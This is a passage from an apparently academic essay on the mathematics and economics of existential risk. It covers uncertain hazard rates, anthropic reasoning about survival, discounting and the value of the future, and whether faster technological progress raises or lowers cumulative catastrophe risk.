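For any set of possible paths, the stated hazard h(t) is the proportional rate at which the averaged survival probability shrinks:

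h(t) = −Ṡ(t)/S(t) = E[δ(t)exp(−Λ(t))] / E[exp(−Λ(t))].

This is an average of the possible hazards, weighting each path by its probability given survival to t. The same formula appears in economics with interest rates in place of hazards. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, asked how to value costs and benefits centuries away when future interest rates are unknown. A dollar at date t is worth exp(−∫r) today, where r is the interest rate, just as the probability of surviving to t is exp(−∫δ). Weitzman mainly argued for averaging these discount factors rather than the rates. Scenarios with high rates eventually contribute almost nothing to that average, so the rate for the far future tends to the lowest one possible. Weitzman acknowledged that Christian Gollier had reached similar conclusions from a different structure and that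 a working paper by Omar Azfar made essentially the same point.

Economists later argued over whether discount factors are the right quantity to average, a dispute known as the Weitzman–Gollier puzzle. The hazard version avoids this dispute because the overall probability of survival is the average of the survival probabilities under each possible hazard, weighted by how likely each hazard is.

Weitzman also showed that when each possible rate is constant, the averaged rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates, using the current weights. In the two-world example the variance is at first 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.01² = 0.000016, so the stated hazard begins to fall by 0.0016 percentage points a year. The fall speeds up until the two worlds are equally likely, then slows as the forecaster grows sure of being in the safe one. If the hazard in each world also changes over time, the stated hazard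 changes at the weighted average of those rates of change minus the variance. The stated hazard can therefore fall even while the hazard rises in every possible world, if the forecaster is uncertain enough about which world is real.

These results require uncertainty about the hazard to persist over time. *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000) states a similar condition for interest rates, that the argument for lower rates in the distant future needs a path that is both uncertain and highly correlated over time. If the hazard were instead redrawn each year, with a 20 percent chance of zero and an 80 percent chance of 1 percent, survival over a century would be 0.450, almost exactly the 0.449 that the average hazard gives, and long-run survival would be zero. Good and bad years would average out, and surviving one year would give no information about the hazard in the next.

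### A continuous range of hazards

Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, reached the same mathematics by studying how people discount delayed rewards. A known, constant risk of losing a promised reward justifies discounting it exponentially. People in experiments behave as if the risk fell with the length of the delay, and uncertainty about a constant hazard can produce that pattern. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* illustrates the idea with an animal whose food store may be raided and a lender whose borrower may default. In Sozou's model, discounting is exactly hyperbolic when the possible hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean k, because the average probability of survival to time t is then 1/(1 + kt).

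That distribution belongs to a family, the gamma distributions, for which the calculation is easy. Suppose the hazard is some unknown constant δ with probability density

f(δ) = bᵃδ^(a−1)e^(−bδ)/Γ(a),

where a and b are positive and Γ(a) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The average hazard is a/b. To find S(t), multiply the density by e^(−δt) and integrate over δ. The effect of the extra factor is to replace b by b + t in the exponent, and the integral comes to

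S(t) = (b/(b + t))ᵃ.

If the unknown hazard has a gamma distribution with shape a and rate b, survival to date t updates that distribution to a gamma with the same shape and rate b + t. The average hazard therefore falls from a/b to the stated a/(b + t).

A larger value of the parameter a means the forecaster is surer, because the standard deviation of the hazard is its average divided by √a. The average is 0.1 percent a year throughout the table.

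| Uncertainty about the hazard | S after 1,000 years | S after 10,000 years | S after 1 million years | S(∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.368 | 0.00005 | about 0 | 0 |
| a = 10 | 0.386 | 0.001 | about 0 | 0 |
| a = 1 | 0.500 | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0 |
| a = 0.1 | 0.787 | 0.630 | 0.398 | 0 |

Two forecasters can agree that the hazard averages 0.1 percent a year, yet one may think survival for 10,000 years almost impossible while the other thinks it more likely than not. The probability of surviving forever is still zero in every row, because the stated hazard falls only like 1/t. The gamma distribution allows hazards arbitrarily close to zero but gives no probability to a hazard of exactly zero.

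### How much depends on the chance of a safe world

On each path, exp(−Λ(t)) falls towards exp(−Λ(∞)) as t grows. These numbers all lie between 0 and 1, so their average converges too, and

S(∞) = E[exp(−Λ(∞))].

Only paths with a finite total hazard add a positive amount to this average; the rest add nothing. The probability of long-run survival is therefore positive exactly when the finite-hazard paths together have positive probability, and it can never exceed that probability. It can be positive even when the average total hazard is infinite. In the two-world example, the average is infinite because there is a 0.8 chance of an infinite total, yet S(∞) is 0.2. Putting the average into the survival formula would wrongly give zero.

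The result depends heavily on the probability of the safe world, which is very hard to estimate. Suppose that, for the same two worlds, one forecaster gives the safe world a probability of 1 percent and another gives it 10 percent. They put the chance of surviving the next century at 37 and 43 percent, but their figures for long-run survival, 1 and 10 percent, differ tenfold. They also couldn't learn from a few centuries of experience whether a "safe" world is safe enough for long-run survival. If its hazard were one in a million a year instead of zero, neither forecaster's figure for the next century would change by more than about 0.00001, but the probability of long-run survival would drop to zero.

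*Extinction risk and longtermism* puts the probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 percent. When a reader asked why not 0.5 or 50 percent, the author replied that the figure was a subjective judgement, though 0.5 seemed too low. The essay quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to be nearly sure that humans will, or won't, last a billion years. That is a good reason not to give safe worlds a probability of zero, which no length of survival could revise, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 1 and 10 percent.

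Even over 1,000 years, the estimated risk depends heavily on the assumed hazard structure. In a preprint, Sepulveda-Jimenez estimates the probability of an unrecoverable collapse within that time under several structures, including a time of perils, and updates the estimates using published forecasts. The medians range from about 0.01 to about 0.49, and the choice of structure accounts for almost all of the spread.

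### Can survivors learn from having survived?

In the two-world example, 100 years without catastrophe raise the probability of the safe world from 0.20 to 0.405. One objection to this update is that a catastrophe would have left no one to observe it, so survivors will find no catastrophe in their past however dangerous their world is.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave this objection its best-known form. Suppose a supervolcano has a probability P of erupting in some past period, and that humanity has a probability Q of surviving an eruption. Given that humanity exists today, the probability that the eruption happened is

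PQ/(1 − P + PQ).

With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1, this is 1/11, so the true probability is 5.5 times the one survivors would infer from their past. The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity, which are the kind the hazard rate describes here.

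The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this conclusion. According to Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter that they could not easily have had different evidence. Suppose there have been n periods with k eruptions, and life survived them all. The probability of that record is proportional to

Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × Qᵏ.

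The last factor does not contain P, so it has no effect on which values of P the record favours. The record favours values close to k/n, just as k heads in n tosses would for a coin's chance of heads. The factor of 5.5 is correct when P is known to be one half, because survivors should then expect to find eruptions in only one period in eleven. But if they don't know P and find that frequency, they should also take into account that life has lasted for n periods, which is strong evidence that eruptions are rare. Thomas compares leaving this out to base-rate neglect, the mistake of interpreting a medical test result without considering how common the disease is.

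Thomas then imagines Jill, a Martian who would exist whatever happened on Earth. Jill learns that life on Earth has lasted for n generations and naturally concludes that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, on Earth, knows the same history. Their knowledge differs only in that Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how that could bear on the risk from volcanoes. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar argument with a planet where the colour of the sky depends on past catastrophes. Observers under a blue sky have, on average, seen fewer catastrophes than the true rate would suggest, but they learn nothing from the colour that they couldn't learn from the historical record.

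Defenders of the objection compare survivors to someone who fishes with a wide-meshed net and learns nothing about small fish. Similarly, if a researcher chose a sample of centenarians for being old, their long lives are no evidence for their diet. If the researcher had picked them at random in their youth and they had all reached 100, their survival would be some evidence for it. Thomas points out that neither sample exactly matches the position of survivors on Earth, so the reply to the objection has to rest on the analysis of the evidence and not on an analogy.

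Accepting the objection also leads to an inconsistency in the two-world example. Today's forecaster can already calculate that the hazard in year 100, given survival until then, will be about 0.6 percent. A survivor in year 100 who refuses to learn from the past century and still says 0.8 percent contradicts that forecast without any new information to justify the change.

Thomas concedes that the argument depends on a disputed choice about when to match one's beliefs to known chances, since a catastrophe changes how many people ever live. In doomsday arguments, that effect on population makes our early place in history a sign that few civilisations last long. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) applies the idea to an unknown number of threats, where a civilisation survives each threat with probability q and the probability of facing N threats shrinks by a factor s for each extra one. Before the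 doomsday correction, the chance of survival is (1 − s)/(1 − sq), or 0.91 when s = 0.5 and q = 0.9. The correction lowers that only to about 0.89. When s is larger than q, many deadly threats seem likely from the start and the correction can push the chance of survival close to zero, so the dispute over doomsday reasoning matters most to people who were already pessimistic.

Even if Thomas is right, survival so far is weak evidence about recent dangers. *Homo sapiens* has lasted about 200,000 years. At a constant natural hazard of 0.007 percent a year, the chance of lasting that long would have been only about one in a million. Nuclear weapons, however, have existed for only about 80 years. A civilisation-ending hazard of 1 percent a year over that time would have left a 45 percent chance of surviving, so survival multiplies the odds that there is no such hazard by only 2.2. For a hazard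 of 0.1 percent a year, the factor is 1.08. For a technology that nobody has built yet, there is no survival record to learn from.

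## How does survival enter an economist's measure of welfare?

To decide how much danger to accept, a planner has to weigh the chance of survival against how well people live while civilisation lasts. (The planner in these models is an imaginary decision-maker who chooses on everyone's behalf.) Let u(C(t)) be the welfare people enjoy per year when they consume C(t). If the catastrophe comes at date T, the welfare enjoyed before it, valued today, is

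∫₀ᵀ e^(−ρt) u(C(t)) dt,

where ρ is the discount rate, the rate at which the planner marks down future welfare for reasons other than the modelled hazard. Nobody knows T, so the planner takes the average over possible dates. The welfare of year t counts only if the catastrophe comes after t, which has probability S(t). Expected welfare is therefore

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) S(t) u(C(t)) dt.

Economists first used this formula for individuals. *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) studied people who don't know how long they will live, and most later work on saving under an uncertain lifespan follows its model. Economists who study catastrophe apply the formula to civilisation instead of a person.

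### The hazard as a discount rate

Writing S(t) as exp(−Λ(t)) turns the weight on year t into exp(−ρt − Λ(t)). This weight shrinks at the rate ρ + δ(t), the sum of the discount rate and the hazard rate. A planner who cares equally about all generations but faces a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year therefore gives future welfare the same weight as a planner who faces no hazard and discounts at 0.1 percent a year.

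The best-known use of this result is in the Stern Review, whose team discounted future welfare at 0.1 percent a year and justified the rate by the risk of extinction alone. At that rate, welfare a century from now keeps 90 percent of its weight. With a further 2 percent a year for impatience, a standard figure in macroeconomics, it keeps 12 percent. (These rates apply to welfare. The rate for money is higher if people are getting richer, because an extra dollar then adds less to their welfare.)

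Impatience and danger have the same effect on the weights, but a planner can reduce only the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore let ρ include unavoidable natural extinction risks and put the man-made hazard in S(t). They also note that the discount rate falls by n if population grows at n percent a year and the planner adds up everyone's welfare.

The formula also implies indifference to a certain kind of risk. Suppose each of the next two centuries can go well or badly. One lottery makes both good or both bad, with equal chances. Another guarantees one good century and one bad, with equal chances of either order. The formula ranks the two lotteries equally. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, calls this temporal risk neutrality and finds it odd in a model of death, whose consequences last longer than those of any other risk. His alternative drops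 pure impatience and applies a concave function φ to total lifetime welfare, so that a person prefers a guaranteed mix of good and bad to a gamble between all good and all bad.

Under that alternative, people discount the future by more than the hazard even though they have no preference for early welfare as such, because those who may die young want to enjoy something first. For example, if every year is worth 1, the hazard is a constant δ, and φ(x) = 1 − e^(−kx), the discount rate is δ + k. Yaari's model gives the same rate with ρ = k. More generally, Bommier proves that for any given pattern of mortality, his model can match Yaari's as closely as one likes, provided the discount rates in Yaari's are positive. The two models can differ when mortality changes. This is a problem for economists of catastrophe, who want to value changes in the hazard but can't tell from behaviour under one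 fixed hazard which model to use. Nearly all of them use Yaari's form, as do the rest of the calculations here.

### Why death has to be worth zero

The welfare integral gives the years after a catastrophe no value at all. To see what this assumes, let u_D be the welfare per year of a world after the catastrophe. Expected welfare in year t is then

S(t)u(C(t)) + (1 − S(t))u_D = u_D + S(t)(u(C(t)) − u_D).

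The first term on the right is the same whatever the planner does. Only the gap between u(C) and u_D affects decisions, so we can set u_D to zero as long as we measure u from the same point.

In an ordinary growth model, nobody has to find that point, because adding a constant to u in every year changes no decision. Here, adding a constant K raises expected welfare by K∫e^(−ρt)S(t)dt, which is larger on safer paths, so the constant affects how much safety the planner chooses.

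The choice can even reverse the model's conclusions. Economists commonly write utility as C^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where γ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. With γ = 1.5 this equals −2/√C, which is negative however rich people are. If the years after extinction count as zero, a planner using this function would welcome extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner instead use

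u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), or log C when γ = 1.

Utility is zero at C = 1, so one unit of consumption is the amount at which being alive is no better than being dead. With γ = 1.5, utility is 2 − 2/√C, which is positive when C > 1 and always stays below 2.

Setting the zero point also determines the value of life. Suppose a person can give up a small amount of consumption c to avoid a small chance p of losing a year of life. Giving up c lowers welfare by u′(C)c, and avoiding the risk raises expected welfare by pu(C), so the person should give up at most p × u(C)/u′(C). The ratio u(C)/u′(C) is the value of a year of life in units of consumption. For γ = 1.5 it is 2C(√C − 1), which is four times annual consumption when C = 9.

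Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose the starting level of consumption so that a year of life today is worth about four times annual consumption per head, close to an estimate of roughly five times for the United States in 2019. Their model therefore implies that people today consume about nine times the amount at which life is no better than death. If they consumed only four times that amount, a year of life would be worth only twice annual consumption, and the case for spending on safety would be weaker.

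Evidence of this kind comes from what people pay to reduce risks to themselves, so it doesn't settle how much the planner should care about people who will never be born if civilisation ends. The welfare integral counts their lost years in full, apart from discounting.

### The value of the future

For a civilisation that has survived to date t, the value of the future is

v(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ e^(−ρ(s−t)) (S(s)/S(t)) u(C(s)) ds.

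This is expected welfare from time t onwards, with the survival probability reset to 1 at t. If welfare per year is a constant u and the hazard is a constant δ, this expected welfare equals u/(ρ + δ).

To find how v moves over time, split the future into the next short interval Δt and everything after it. The interval yields welfare of about uΔt. Civilisation then still exists with probability 1 − δΔt, and the planner marks down what follows by a factor of 1 − ρΔt:

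v(t) ≈ uΔt + (1 − ρΔt)(1 − δΔt)v(t + Δt).

Subtracting v(t + Δt) from both sides, dividing by Δt and letting the interval shrink gives

v̇ = (ρ + δ)v − u.

The equation can be rearranged as ρv = u + v̇ − δv, which treats v as the value of an asset. The return the planner requires, ρv, equals this year's welfare, u, plus the growth in the asset's value, v̇, minus the expected loss, δv, from a catastrophe that would wipe it out. The equation also has solutions in which v grows without limit only because the planner expects it to keep growing, as in a price bubble. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rule these out by requiring e^(−ρt)v(t) to tend to zero.

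A catastrophe at date t replaces v(t) with zero, so averting an otherwise certain one is worth v(t). Lowering the hazard rate by a small amount ε for a short time Δt averts the catastrophe with probability εΔt, so it is worth εΔt × v(t).

With ρ = 2 percent, constant welfare and a permanent hazard of 0.1 percent a year, v is 1/0.021, or 47.6 years of welfare at its present level. If a year of life is worth four years' consumption, the future is worth about 190 years' consumption. A measure that lowered the chance of catastrophe this year by one in 10,000 would then justify giving up about 1.9 percent of the year's consumption. (The conversion into consumption holds only for small sacrifices, because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last.)

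This price depends on later hazards as well as later prosperity. People have less reason to pay to survive the present crisis if they expect great danger after it, because the future they would be protecting is likely to be short.

### Catastrophes the planner can influence

Environmental economists were the first to build hazards of this kind into planning problems. Gan cites Cropper (1976), Clarke and Reed (1994) and Tsur and Zemel (1996) for models in which the probability of a catastrophe depends on a stock that the planner controls, such as accumulated pollution. Gan's own model of AI development adds a second stock, safety knowledge, which lowers the hazard.

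The harm from adding to a dangerous stock, such as pollution, depends on the value of the future, v. If the hazard rate is h(X), where X is the amount of pollution, one more unit left in place for a year raises the chance of catastrophe that year by about h′(X) and reduces expected welfare by about h′(X)v. If a unit adds 0.001 percentage points to the annual hazard and v is 47.6 years of welfare, the expected loss is 0.000476 years of welfare, or about four hours' worth, for every year the unit stays there.

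In such models, a hazard that depends on pollution gives the planner a reason to pollute less. But any hazard, controllable or not, also raises the planner's discount rate, which is a reason to consume more now and worry less about later damage. If nobody can influence the hazard, only the second effect remains.

Baranzini and Bourguignon (1995) asked when the growth path with the highest expected discounted welfare also has the lowest probability of catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare their work with that paper and report that, in their own model, maximizing welfare never coincides perfectly with minimizing the probability of catastrophe. The gap between the two can be very large at ordinary discount rates.

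### How little long-run survival matters to a discounting planner

Two hypothetical futures have the same constant welfare per year. In the first, the hazard stays at 0.1 percent a year forever. In the second, it starts at 0.1 percent and falls by 1 percent a year. Long-run survival S(∞) is zero in the first future and 0.905 in the second.

At ρ = 2 percent, a planner values the first future at 47.6 years of welfare, the second at 48.4, and a world with no hazard at 50. The planner would therefore prefer the first future, in which catastrophe is eventually certain, if it offered just 1.6 percent more welfare each year.

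This is because the two survival curves separate mostly in years that discounting has left with little weight. The chance of survival is 0.905 in the first future and 0.939 in the second after 100 years, and 0.819 and 0.917 after 200 years. But at a 2 percent discount rate in a perfectly safe world, all the years beyond the first century carry only 13.5 percent of the total weight, and those beyond the second carry only 1.8 percent.

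The ranking becomes much more lopsided as the discount rate ρ falls. Multiplying v by ρ helps show this. The weights ρe^(−ρt) add up to 1 over all future time, so ρv is a weighted average of expected welfare per year, on a scale where extinction is 0 and present welfare is 1.

| Discount rate ρ | v, constant hazard (years) | v, falling hazard (years) | ρv, constant hazard | ρv, falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
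| 2% | 47.6 | 48.4 | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| 1% | 90.9 | 95.2 | 0.909 | 0.952 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 913 | 0.500 | 0.913 |
| 0.01% | 909 | 9,058 | 0.091 | 0.906 |
| 0.001% | 990 | 90,493 | 0.010 | 0.905 |
| Limit as ρ → 0 | 1,000 | infinite | 0 | 0.905 |

In the last row, average welfare equals S(∞). This holds more generally. If welfare per year settles down to some level ū, then

ρv → S(∞) × ū as ρ → 0.

This is because S(t)u(C(t)) stays very close to S(∞)ū after some date M. The years before M have a total weight of 1 − e^(−ρM), which shrinks to zero as ρ approaches zero. When ρ is small, nearly all the weight therefore falls on years in which expected welfare is close to S(∞)ū.

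Welfare levels off in this way in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model when γ is above 1 and consumption grows without limit, because utility approaches its ceiling of 1/(γ − 1). If γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so growth in welfare can offset a falling chance of survival, and S(∞) is no longer decisive by itself.

When S(∞) is zero on both paths, it cannot rank them, even if their life expectancies differ greatly. The v columns reflect such differences because, with constant welfare and no discounting, v is life expectancy multiplied by welfare per year.

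The last row is also relevant to the Stern Review's approach. Someone who discounts only for the risk of extinction, at a constant 0.1 percent a year, values a future of constant welfare at 1,000 years. If the same person thought the hazard would fall by 1 percent a year, the value would be infinite. The value is finite only because the hazard is assumed never to fall, and this assumption is easy to miss when the hazard appears only as a discount rate. Including the natural risk of extinction makes the value finite even with a falling hazard, but it is still hundreds of times the value under the constant hazard.

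### Why more danger need not make safety more valuable

People who think the risk of extinction is high usually conclude that reducing it is extremely valuable. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad (2023) uses a simple model without discounting to argue that the first belief undermines the second. In *Summary*, an account of that paper, Harris (2023) credits the model to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

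Suppose each century of human existence is worth w, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, which has probability (1 − r)ⁱ for the i-th century from now. The future is therefore worth

V = w[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = w(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20 percent a century the future is worth 4w, and with 0.1 percent it is worth 999w.

Suppose this century's risk is removed but later centuries stay as they were. Humanity is then certain to survive this century and faces the same prospects afterward as before, so the future is worth w + V. The gain is w, whatever r is. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains fw, so halving it raises the value of the future from 4w to 4.5w if the risk is 20 percent a century, and from 49w to 49.5w if it is 2 percent. When the risk per century is higher, removing this century's risk is more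 likely to save humanity, but the future it saves is worth less, and the two effects cancel exactly.

The same cancellation occurs in continuous time. With no discounting and a constant hazard δ, the future is worth u/δ. Eliminating the hazard for a century adds 100 years of welfare for any value of δ, because the future after that century is still worth u/δ.

If we measure risk reduction in percentage points rather than as a fraction of the risk, a given reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. Surviving this century is worth w + V, or w/r, so cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5w when the risk r is 0.2 percent and 0.005w when it is 20 percent.

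Several changes to the model raise the value of safety without restoring the usual conclusion. *High risk, low reward* considers a world in which the i-th century is worth i² times as much as the present one. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 4.5w if the risk is 20 percent a century, and 49,950w if it is 0.2 percent. Even permanently lowering the risk in every century has limited value if much of the risk remains. Halving a 20 percent risk permanently raises the value of the future from 4w to 9w.

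A later fall in risk changes the result far more. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, counting this one, and then drops to a much lower level q. The safe era, once reached, is worth w(1 − q)/q. Removing all of this century's risk now gains

w[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × w(1 − q)/q.

The first term is never more than w. The second is the extra chance of reaching the safe era multiplied by that era's value. The table gives the total gain, in multiples of w, when the present risk is 20 percent a century.

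| Later risk per century, q | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.2 | 8.8 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 82.5 | 27.7 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.01% | 1,600 | 820 | 269 | 29.8 | 1.0 |

Reducing this century's risk is extremely valuable if the danger is short-lived and later centuries are very safe. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the gain falls back to about w, because humanity has almost no chance of surviving the other 49. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20 percent daily chance of dying for a weekend with one who faces it for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on survival, while the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

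Greater risk can also make safety more valuable if the period of danger is brief. The second term depends on r through r(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹, which rises until r reaches 1/N and then falls. If the danger ends after this century, the gain from removing it is proportional to the risk. If it lasts five centuries, the term peaks at a risk of 20 percent a century. A higher risk therefore weakens the case for safety only if the danger lasts long enough. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall as far and as soon as the case for safety requires.

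A reader of *Extinction risk and longtermism* objects that critics such as Thorstad pay too little attention to uncertainty about the model. The objection is reasonable, but its strength depends on what is uncertain. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is 20 percent in every century and a 10 percent chance that it is 0.1 percent in every century. Removing this century's risk gains w in either case, so the expected gain is still w. Suppose instead that this century's risk is certainly 20 percent, with a 90 percent chance that it stays there and a 10 percent chance that it drops to 0.1 percent from next century on. Surviving this century is then worth 5w if the risk stays at 20 percent and 1,000w if it drops. The expected gain from removing this century's risk is 0.2 × (0.9 × 5w + 0.1 × 1,000w) = 20.9w, of which 20w comes from the 10 percent chance that the risk drops.

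## Does faster technological progress raise or lower the total hazard?

In the last example, nearly all the value of removing this century's risk came from the chance that the risk would soon fall. If better technology makes it fall, faster progress would start the safe period earlier. But faster progress could also bring new dangers sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. To see which effect is larger, we can hold policy fixed and change only the speed of progress.

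Whether faster progress raises or lowers the total hazard depends on how technology creates danger. A state hazard comes from living with a given level of technology and accumulates with time spent at that level, while a transition hazard comes from developing new technology and accumulates with progress. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, appears to have originated the distinction in his book *Superintelligence*, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *State vs. step risk*.

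Nuclear weapons are hazardous both to develop and to keep. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, recalls the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when American designers expected a thermonuclear blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The unexpected fallout caused many deaths. The danger that a state will use the weapons it already has, by contrast, adds up every year, even if nobody designs another bomb.

The EA Forum entry argues that most existential risk comes from transitions, because man-made risks are much larger than natural ones and tend to be transition risks. Nuclear arsenals make this doubtful, since they are man-made but much of their hazard accumulates over time.

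### Adding up the hazard by level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start with the case where the hazard rate, δ(A), depends only on the technology level A. They assume that δ(A) is always positive and that A rises without limit. The hazard rate can rise or fall as technology advances, because a given level of technology can include both the ability to engineer pathogens and the ability to detect them.

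Over a short time dt, technology rises by dA = Ȧdt, so dt = dA/Ȧ. Putting this into the total hazard gives

Λ(∞) = ∫₀^∞ δ(A(t)) dt = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA,

where the second integral runs from today's technology level, A₀, to infinity. In that integral, Ȧ is the speed at which civilisation passes level A, and 1/Ȧ is the time it spends there per unit of technology. The total hazard is therefore the hazard rate at each level, multiplied by the time spent at that level, added up over all levels.

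Acceleration raises Ȧ, the speed at which the economy moves through the same sequence of technology levels, without changing the hazard rate δ(A) at each level. The economy spends less time at every level it passes at the higher speed, so each of those levels adds less to the cumulative hazard. If the cumulative hazard is finite, acceleration therefore lowers it.

Suppose civilisation has to pass through two stages before it reaches lasting safety. The hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year in the first stage and 1 percent in the second, and each stage takes 50 years at the present speed. The total hazard is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, and the probability of long-run survival is 0.58. At twice the speed, each stage takes 25 years, the total hazard is 0.275, and the probability of long-run survival is 0.76.

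People living through the faster path might well think it was a mistake, because they enter the dangerous stage in year 25 instead of year 50, and their chance of surviving the first 50 years is 0.76, compared with 0.95 on the slower path. The faster path has the higher survival probability only after about year 73. A reader of Aschenbrenner's early draft objected that acceleration seems to raise the risk over the next 100 years, and it would do so in this example if the first stage were longer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down.

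A higher hazard rate therefore does not necessarily mean a higher total hazard. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes a case without mitigation in which faster growth raises the hazard of extinction. Whether long-run survival also falls in such a case depends on how long the higher hazard lasts.

With a pure state hazard, faster progress lowers the total hazard most when the hazard rate is highest. Doubling the speed of progress for one year covers two years' progress in one, which removes a year's worth of hazard. That lowers the total by 0.01 when the hazard rate is 1 percent a year, but only by 0.001 when it is 0.1 percent.

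The gain also requires civilisation to stay ahead of its old path. Suppose it uses more advanced technology for ten years and then returns to that path. If the annual hazard rate during those years is 0.3 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the cumulative hazard rises by 0.02. If the more advanced technology is safer, the cumulative hazard falls.

### When the total hazard is infinite

A temporary acceleration removes only a finite amount of hazard. If the total hazard is infinite, the remainder is too, so the probability of long-run survival is zero with or without the acceleration. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that, with a pure state hazard, acceleration either raises the chance of surviving forever or leaves it unchanged.

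Faster technological progress can do great harm by cutting life expectancy. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.01 percent a year at today's level of technology and 1 percent a year at every later level. A civilisation that stays at today's level can expect to last 10,000 years, while one that advances immediately can expect to last 100 years.

A permanent acceleration can make an infinite total hazard finite, but raising the speed by a constant factor is not enough. Doubling Ȧ at every level of A halves the total, which is still infinite. The ratio of the new speed to the old must grow without bound. For example, let δ(A) = 0.01/A. If A = 1 + t, the hazard rate is 0.01/(1 + t) and the total is infinite. If A = (1 + t)², the hazard rate is 0.01/(1 + t)², the total is 0.01, and the probability of long-run survival is about 0.99.

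### Why stopping can make catastrophe certain

If technology stops for good at some level Â, the hazard rate stays constant at δ(Â), so the probability of long-run survival is zero. This holds even if Â is much safer than the levels beyond it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would live through the century's nuclear standoffs again, and with enough repetitions a standoff would presumably end in catastrophe.

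In the words of Aschenbrenner, in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)*, "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". The first half of this follows from the model. The second half needs a further assumption, that δ(A) falls far enough at high levels of technology, and nothing so far supports it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that without a theory of policy, anyone who speeds up progress for the sake of survival is acting on "blind hope". (Their theory of policy, in which richer societies spend more on safety, strengthens the case for speed.)

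A reader of Aschenbrenner's draft challenged the assumption that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. The reader argued that the hazard should fall close to zero if growth halted for 1,000 years, and that a sudden leap in technology should still carry much of the risk. During a halt, people might learn to manage the technology they already have. If that made the hazard rate decline exponentially during a permanent halt, the long-run probability of survival would be positive without further progress. If the hazard did depend only on the level of technology, civilisation could leap over the most dangerous levels and escape their hazard completely, because it would spend no time there. That is hard to believe of any real technology, which suggests that progress carries a hazard of its own.

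### When progress itself is dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the transition hazard, leaving out policy, as

δ = cA^α Ȧ^ζ,

where c is a positive constant. The exponent α determines how the danger changes with the level of technology, and ζ determines how it changes with speed. With ζ = 0 this is a state hazard again. With ζ above zero, the hazard rate is zero whenever progress stops.

The same change of variable gives

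Λ(∞) = ∫ cA^α Ȧ^(ζ−1) dA.

Faster progress raises the hazard rate in proportion to Ȧ^ζ, but the time spent at each level of technology is inversely proportional to Ȧ. Acceleration therefore lowers the total hazard if ζ is below 1, raises it if ζ is above 1, and leaves it unchanged if ζ = 1.

At its present speed, civilisation would add 0.2 to the cumulative hazard by passing through a given range of technology, and would have a 0.819 chance of surviving it. The table shows what happens if civilisation doubles that speed.

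| ζ | Hazard rate multiplied by | Hazard over the range | Chance of surviving the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.905 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.141 | 0.868 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.819 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 0.283 | 0.754 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.400 | 0.670 |

To interpret ζ, we can think of each unit of technology as an experiment. If ζ = 1, an experiment has the same chance of causing the catastrophe however many others are under way. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when run at the same time than when run one after another, perhaps because two simultaneous accidents would overwhelm the people who have to contain them. If ζ is below 1, experiments are less dangerous when run at the same time.

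The total hazard can be infinite even when the speed of progress doesn't affect it. If technology grows at a constant rate, each doubling of A carries 2^(α+ζ) times the hazard of the previous one. If progress never ends, the total is finite only if α + ζ is negative, so that each doubling is less dangerous than the last. Jones's Russian roulette model corresponds to α = −1 and ζ = 1, which makes every doubling equally dangerous, so catastrophe is certain if the doublings never end. If each doubling adds 0.05 to the total hazard, 20 doublings add 1 and leave a survival probability of 0.37, whether they take 200 years or 2,000.

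### Drawing balls from an urn

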